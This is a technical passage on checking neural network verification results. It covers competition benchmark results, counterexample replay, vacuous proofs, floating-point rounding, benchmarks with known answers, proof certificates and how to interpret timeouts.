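The Lyapunov benchmark separates the tools most clearly. It contains a controller for a drone that moves in a vertical plane, a Lyapunov function V, and a small ReLU network that approximates the drone's motion. Each query covers a random ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The property holds for 68 rings, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved it for any of them. NNV solved 9 instances and PyRAT solved 8, all by finding counterexamples. The proofs apply to the network that approximates the motion, so a guarantee for the real drone also needs a bound on the approximation error.

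The cersyve benchmark is the closest to the controller example. A safety certificate is a function that marks some states as safe. Each marked state must satisfy the constraints and lead to another marked state. The benchmark combines the certificate, the controller and the system's motion into one network, with one output for each condition. The property being checked holds in six of the 12 instances.

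The monotonicity scores are weak evidence of how well a tool proves properties, because the property fails in all 50 instances and a tool only had to find counterexamples. The comparison of two ACAS Xu networks is a better test because the property holds in 46 of its 50 instances. α,β-CROWN proved all 46, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 34 and CORA 28.

The LinearizeNN benchmark has become too easy to show which of the leading tools is better. SobolBox also solved all 60 instances, although it only samples inputs and searches for the largest and smallest outputs. Its developer describes its "holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound.

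### Replaying a counterexample

A counterexample is easy to check, and the check does not require any trust in the solver:

1. Take only the input from the solver's answer, and ignore the output it lists.
2. Test the input against every input constraint.
3. Run the original network on it, with the software that will run it in use.
4. Test the output constraints and the coupled constraints, using this input and the output just computed.

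The third step should use the original network even if the solver worked on one with added neurons. If any test fails, the query is undecided.

Bad counterexamples are common. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 955 incorrect results from a new tool called Agate. Its developer traced part of the poor result to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. On the SafeNLP benchmark, other tools found 662 violated instances and Agate received 661 penalties, so Agate may well have identified the violations correctly but written out the wrong inputs.

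Tolerating a small error in a constraint changes the problem. The controller's next state equals x for negative x, so it reaches the limit of −1 exactly at x = −1. If a solver returns x = −1.00001, the next state is below the limit, but the input is outside [−1, 1]. Someone who tolerates input errors of up to 0.0001 would accept this as a counterexample to a property that holds.

Earlier competitions allowed such tolerances, so in principle both "holds" and "fails" could count as correct for the same instance. Since 2026, the organisers have allowed no error in the inputs and an error of at most 0.0001 in the output constraints. A counterexample that needs this allowance still earns full points, but it does not count against a tool that proved the property.

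The cruise control results contain at least one such disagreement. α,β-CROWN decided all 50 instances and reported 16 violations, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17. Each of those two tools therefore reported a counterexample to at least one instance that α,β-CROWN had proved, yet no tool was penalized. The most likely explanation is a counterexample within the tolerance.

A user who finds such a borderline counterexample can have the solver search for a larger violation. If the controller's output must be at least −0.4, for example, x = −0.80001 violates the limit by only 0.000005. Searching for an output of −0.44 or less gives an input such as −0.9, where the violation is 0.05, which is too large to be a rounding error.

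### Ruling out an empty query

A query also has no solution if the conditions on its input contradict each other, and a proof that rests on such a contradiction is called vacuous. For example, if the user swaps the controller's limits and writes x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1, no x satisfies both, so the solver correctly reports "unsatisfiable" for every requirement.

A solver would not normally treat contradictory constraints as an error, because contradictions often arise during a search from impossible combinations of neuron phases, and closing those cases is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count a case as verified if its constraints cannot be met within the input box. The VNN-LIB 2.0 type system catches wrong dimensions and mismatched number types, but not contradictions.

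To rule out a vacuous proof, the user removes the description of the violation, keeps all the assumptions, and searches for any point that satisfies them. If the assumptions are linear and concern only the input, one linear program is enough. If they also involve the network, the search is itself a reachability query. For example, a user might want to prove a property of the controller only for states where its output is below −0.6. The input interval is nonempty, but the output never falls below −0.5, so there are no such states. The same problem can occur in the Lyapunov benchmark, where a ring may lie entirely outside the input box.

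The point the solver returns should be replayed like any counterexample. Testing a familiar input by hand is also useful. For example, if a network expects pixel values from 0 to 1 but the query sets limits from 0 to 255, the input set is not empty, but it contains hardly any of the intended images. Testing a real image with a known label will expose the mismatch.

### Tightening the requirement until it fails

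The next check is to make the requirement stricter until it is false and see whether the solver finds a counterexample. The controller's next state must be at most 1, and its true maximum is 0.5. With a limit of 0.4, the solver should return an input above 0.8, such as 0.9, where the next state is 0.45. If the solver still reports that the property holds, there is a mistake in the query, the network file or the solver.

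Each side of a requirement needs its own test. Raising the controller's lower limit from −1 to −0.99 should produce a counterexample near x = −1. If the user forgot the lower limit, testing only the upper limit would not reveal the mistake.

Repeated halving then finds the limit at which the answer changes, which should be 0.5 for the upper side. Random inputs give an independent estimate, because the largest next state they produce can't exceed the true maximum. If the solver proves a limit of 0.45 and a sample gives 0.48, the proof is wrong. With a larger network, the solver may time out on limits close to the true maximum, where its bounds have to be most accurate. An interval is then enough, with a proof at one end and a counterexample at the other.

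One can also change the network without changing its outputs. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that neurons with a fixed phase become undetermined, which makes verification harder but leaves the function the same. One way to do this for a neuron that always outputs its weighted sum z is to replace it with

ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c,

which equals z but has two neurons that change phase at z = c. In exact arithmetic, the verdict must be the same on both networks, so a proof on one and a valid counterexample on the other reveal a bug.

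None of these tests proves that a "holds" verdict is correct. They mainly catch mistakes in the query and bugs that affect many inputs. A solver could pass them all and still miss a violation in a small part of the input set.

### Rounding errors

Most solvers reason about networks as functions on the real numbers, but computers run them with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Suppose an engineer replaced the controller with

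N(x) = ReLU(x + 10⁸) − 10⁸.

In exact arithmetic, the network outputs x for every x in [−1, 1], so the next state is 0.5x and the requirement holds. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so x + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸ and the network outputs 0 for every x. At x = 0.8 the next state is 1.2, and the requirement fails. A solver that uses exact or 64-bit arithmetic would prove the property even though it fails for the network in use.

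In 32-bit arithmetic, the order of additions can change the result. For example, 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but smaller errors of the same kind occur in their computations, so two programs can compute different outputs from the same file. Ladner and colleagues therefore used one fixed version of the software that replays counterexamples, which makes the results repeatable but doesn't make them valid on every machine.

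Rounding can also affect the solver. If a true upper bound is 0.00000001 and the solver rounds it to 0, it may close a case that contains a violation. A solver can prevent this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. For the verdict to hold for the network as it actually runs, the solver also has to allow for rounding in each of the network's operations.

PyRAT's team claims floating-point soundness. The claim is unrestricted in the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, and the tool ran on a machine without a GPU that year. In 2026 the team limited the claim to CPUs and ran the tool on a machine with a GPU. A user who needs this guarantee should therefore check whether PyRAT produced the proof on the CPU or the GPU.

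VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the assumption explicit through the query's number type. The type float32 specifies 32-bit arithmetic, while real, used in the controller query above, lets the solver ignore rounding. The standard does not yet allow comparisons between different number types, so a user can't directly ask whether a 32-bit network stays within 0.001 of its 64-bit version. There is also no formal definition of what an ONNX file computes, so Roy and colleagues leave that part of the standard open.

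As with strict inequalities, the practical protection is to add a margin to the requirement. To choose its size, one can run the network on many inputs in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and compare the outputs. If they never differ by more than 0.00001, a margin of 0.001 leaves plenty of room, although untested inputs could still produce larger differences. In the example with 10⁸, the same test would show a difference of up to 1.

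### Benchmarks with known answers

The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown" or a timeout, and deducts 150 for an incorrect answer. The correct answer is usually not known in advance, so the organisers accept "holds" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A false proof is therefore not penalised if nobody finds the violation.

On vision transformers, a type of image classifier, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's lead is surprising because on CIFAR-100 image classifiers it had proved only 35 instances, against 127 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's answers on the transformers may be right, but the benchmark's proposers had removed the instances where an attack easily found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

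Two other benchmarks address this problem. SAT ReLU contains 100 networks built from logical formulas, much like those in the hardness proofs. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses. Half are satisfiable, and the correct answers are known. SoundnessBench, by the α,β-CROWN team, has 60 instances, some of which contain planted counterexamples that gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find.

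| Tool | SAT ReLU: proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect | SoundnessBench: proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

"Incorrect" includes missing and invalid counterexamples, so these numbers do not show how many proofs were false. NeuralSAT answered all of SAT ReLU correctly but received 8 penalties on SoundnessBench and 86 on SafeNLP, so passing one such benchmark is weak evidence that a tool is reliable. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN solved six more instances than Vibecheck but scored lower because of one incorrect answer. The α,β-CROWN team also designed SoundnessBench, which may have helped the tool find the planted counterexamples.

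Over all the main benchmarks, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v (a Python successor to NNV) and Bright had no incorrect results. However, the competition would have missed any false proof that no other tool refuted. The organisers are considering using the known answers directly where they exist.

### Proof certificates

A solver can also give reasons for "holds" that a separate program can check. For a linear program without a solution, these reasons are a list of multipliers. In the controller example, leaving the interval at the top requires 1.5x − a₁ + 0.5a₂ > 1, where a₁ and a₂ are the neurons' outputs. The certificate multiplies three valid inequalities by three numbers:

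| Inequality | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x − a₁ ≤ 0 | 1 | x − a₁ ≤ 0 |
| 0.5x + a₂ ≤ 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25x + 0.5a₂ ≤ 0.25 |
| x ≤ 1 | 0.25 | 0.25x ≤ 0.25 |

Adding the results gives 1.5x − a₁ + 0.5a₂ ≤ 0.5, so the next state cannot exceed 1. The checker has to confirm that each inequality follows from the network and the input set, that no multiplier is negative, and that the sum is correct. It can do this with exact fractions, and the check doesn't depend on how the solver found the multipliers.

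The solver's multipliers may be slightly wrong. If it returns 0.49 instead of 0.5 for the second inequality, the checker can cover the missing 0.01a₂ with the limit a₂ ≤ 1 and the missing part of x with x ≤ 1. The bound becomes 0.51 instead of 0.5, which still proves the requirement. Rounding in the solver therefore cannot make a correct checker accept a false claim about the exact network.

If the solver splits the problem into cases, the certificate needs multipliers for every closed case, and the checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole input set. The certificate grows with the number of cases, which can reach millions. A valid certificate does not show that the query expresses what the user meant, and a certificate based on real arithmetic does not account for rounding in the network.

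The competition does not yet require certificates. Ladner and colleagues call them a longer-term goal, and Roy and colleagues argue that the lack of a formal definition for VNN-LIB 1.0 queries held back the development of certificates.

### Timeouts and "unknown"

A timeout, an "unknown" result, or a crash (for example, from lack of memory) is not evidence that the property holds or that it fails. Some "holds" answers also need checking, because NNV and n2v include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

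Confusing these answers can change a conclusion. For one benchmark, Kaulen trained image classifiers to be robust and tested 10,000 images per network with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds each. The table shows results for two CIFAR-10 networks, with pixel changes of up to 2/255.

| Network | Proved robust | Timed out | Possible share of robust images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
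| Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

If timeouts count as failures, the standard network looks more robust by almost 6 percentage points. But the wide network could be more robust, because the solver left more than twice as many of its images undecided. Rerunning the undecided images with more time, another tool or a smaller input box might settle the comparison.
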